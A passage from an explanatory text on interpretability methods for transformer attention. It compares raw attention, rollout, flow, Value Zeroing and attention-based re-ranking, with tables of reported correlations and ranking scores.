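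On the Wikipedia texts that Clark and colleagues had used, BERT's effective attention lacked two peaks found in its raw attention, one on [SEP] in the middle layers and a sharp one on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Full stops and commas still received more effective attention than [SEP] and [CLS]. Brunner and colleagues conclude that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. In the example, [SEP] supplies 0.8 of an output of 1, but its effective attention is only 0.2 because the other tokens could have supplied the same output. So a peak can disappear because its contribution is replaceable, not only because it is small. The reverse error can occur in texts of 64 tokens or fewer, where there is usually nothing to remove, so [SEP] keeps its full weight even if its value vector is tiny. Vector lengths measure more directly how much a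 token adds.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema developed two ways to follow attention from an upper layer back to the input. Both start by averaging a layer's heads into one matrix $W$ and mixing it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\,\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(1)}=A^{(1)}$$

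Each entry of $\tilde A^{(l)}$ adds up all the paths from an input word to a position in layer $l$, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. It then computes the largest total flow from the position back to each word.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, on a small encoder that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The paper measures a word's importance by replacing it with a token for unknown words and recording how the probability of the correct answer changes. It then reports the rank correlation between this blank-out score and the attention from the classification token, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

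| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention explains predictions well in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word, but poorly from the second layer on. Tracing attention back through the earlier layers raises the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to about 0.7.

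The improvement nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment. On 100 examples, the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The small encoder, unlike DistilBERT, had no pre-training, and attention in its upper layers was nearly uniform, so the methods' success on it doesn't show that they work when attention peaks strongly on separators.

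The formula suggests that rollout, at least, can't detect when attention to [SEP] adds nothing to a word's vector, because it uses only the attention weights. If every token in every layer gives 0.8 of its attention to [SEP], rollout attributes 0.4 of a word's vector to [SEP] after one layer, 0.6 after two and almost 0.8 after twelve. These shares would be the same if the value vectors of [SEP] were all zero.

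### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead measure what changes when a token contributes nothing. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in all heads of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between the altered and the original output for token $i$:

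$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\;\tilde x_i\right)$$

The method was tested on sentences in which a single cue determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is "pictures". Pre-trained BERT-base chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must be using the cue in nearly all cases. A good measure should therefore show that the masked position takes in information from the cue.

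Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random numbers did. Peaks on separators would explain part of this. If [SEP] gets 0.8 in a ten-token sentence, the other nine tokens get 0.022 each on average, while random scores give every token an average of 0.1. But raw attention also did worse than random when only the tokens' ranking by score counted, so the weight taken by separators isn't the whole reason. Value Zeroing gave the cue words higher scores than the other measures of context mixing did across all layers.

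Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of a probe and with blank-out importance. The probe measured how easily a classifier could distinguish singular from plural using the masked token's vector in each layer.

| Measure | Correlation with the probe, by layer | Correlation with blank-out, pre-trained BERT | Correlation with blank-out, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
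| Attention weight times vector length | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The blank-out comparison used rollout to combine the layers. Value Zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the variation in importance unexplained. Blank-out may also favour Value Zeroing, because both work by removing information. The evidence against raw attention is stronger, because raw attention failed all three tests in a pre-trained encoder on a task where the right answer is known.

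### A sentiment classifier that attends to [SEP]

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT classifies the review "The plot was terrible." as negative. One head in the last layer puts 0.8 of its attention on [SEP], 0.1 on "terrible" and 0.1 on the other tokens combined. A reader might conclude that the classifier did not use the words, or that it based its prediction on a summary of the review held at [SEP].

If the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, the last-layer attention rows of all other tokens have no effect on the prediction, however strong their peaks are. The table therefore covers the [CLS] row, and compares the results expected if the value vector of [SEP] is nearly zero with those expected if it carries the sentiment.

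| Check | [SEP] value nearly zero | [SEP] value carries the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | Prediction may change, because a word with a longer vector gets the 0.8 | Prediction may change, because the signal is lost |
| Remove the weight on [SEP] and rescale | Prediction may change, because all other weights grow fivefold | Prediction may change, because the signal is lost |
| Effective attention | Usually still 0.8, because the text is short | Usually still 0.8 |
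| Attention rollout | Depends only on the weights | Same result |
| Weight times vector length | Small for [SEP] | Large for [SEP] |
| Value Zeroing of [SEP] | Near zero, if its values are short in all 12 heads | Large |

Only the last two checks distinguish the two cases, because the others either ignore the value vectors or change what the head takes from the remaining tokens. If the last two both give small values, [SEP] is not the reason for the prediction, but the head may still affect it through the attention weight of 0.1 on "terrible".

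Blanking out "terrible" is a more useful test for most readers. If the probability of a negative prediction falls sharply, the classifier relied on that word, whichever heads carried the information.

### What a head does in general

Describing a head's general role requires no claim about any single prediction. For example, the claim that a BERT head links objects to their verbs is based on thousands of sentences and a comparison with fixed offsets, and it could be true even if removing the head did not change the model's predictions. Descriptions of heads in the upper layers still have to refer to positions rather than words.

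Knowing a head's role may not explain why a model succeeds on one input and fails on another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models that sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. When the forbidden word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently. In the StarCoder2 code models, the attention patterns of individual heads did predict correctness, but only weakly.

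### Attention as a signal for ranking documents

Attention can also be useful as data for another task. Here the weights only have to correlate with something of interest, and researchers can check this against known answers. In-Context Re-ranking, a method for search engines, puts a query and a set of candidate documents into one prompt for a decoder. It scores each document by the attention that its tokens receive from the query, then subtracts the attention they receive when the query is just "N/A":

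$$s_d=\sum_{j\in d}\bigl(a_j(\text{query})-a_j(\text{N/A})\bigr)$$

The subtraction removes attention that doesn't depend on the query. If a full stop in a document receives the same attention regardless of the query, it adds nothing to the score. The subtraction can therefore cancel peaks that would mislead a reader of the raw weights.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Relevance Emerges*, tested which layers carry the relevance signal in five decoders. Ranking quality was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. The best single layer was the 19th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the 17th of 32 in Mistral 7B and the 11th of 28 in Qwen3 0.6B. They used two datasets to choose four neighbouring layers for each model, then tested those layers on nine other datasets, with 100 candidates per query. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from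 0 to 1.

| Model | All layers | Four selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.447 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.449 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.418 | 0.416 |

A standard keyword method, BM25, scored 0.380, so attention contains information about relevance in all five models. Selecting layers clearly improved ranking only in the two larger Qwen models, but it also cut the running time by 30% to 50%, because the model can stop before its upper layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the final layers are specialised for predicting the next token. BERT is trained on a different task, so the best layers for ranking could be elsewhere in an encoder.

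In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use raw attention scores instead of softmax weights to trace generated text back to the parts of the prompt it came from. They argue that softmax exaggerates attention sinks and flattens moderate differences between other tokens. Their method compares the raw scores between generated text and prompt with those within the generated text. Using only 2% of the heads in Llama models, they report attribution accuracy 2% to 3% higher than that of earlier methods. However, softmax cancels any shift shared by all of a token's scores, so part of a difference in raw scores may have no effect on the model.
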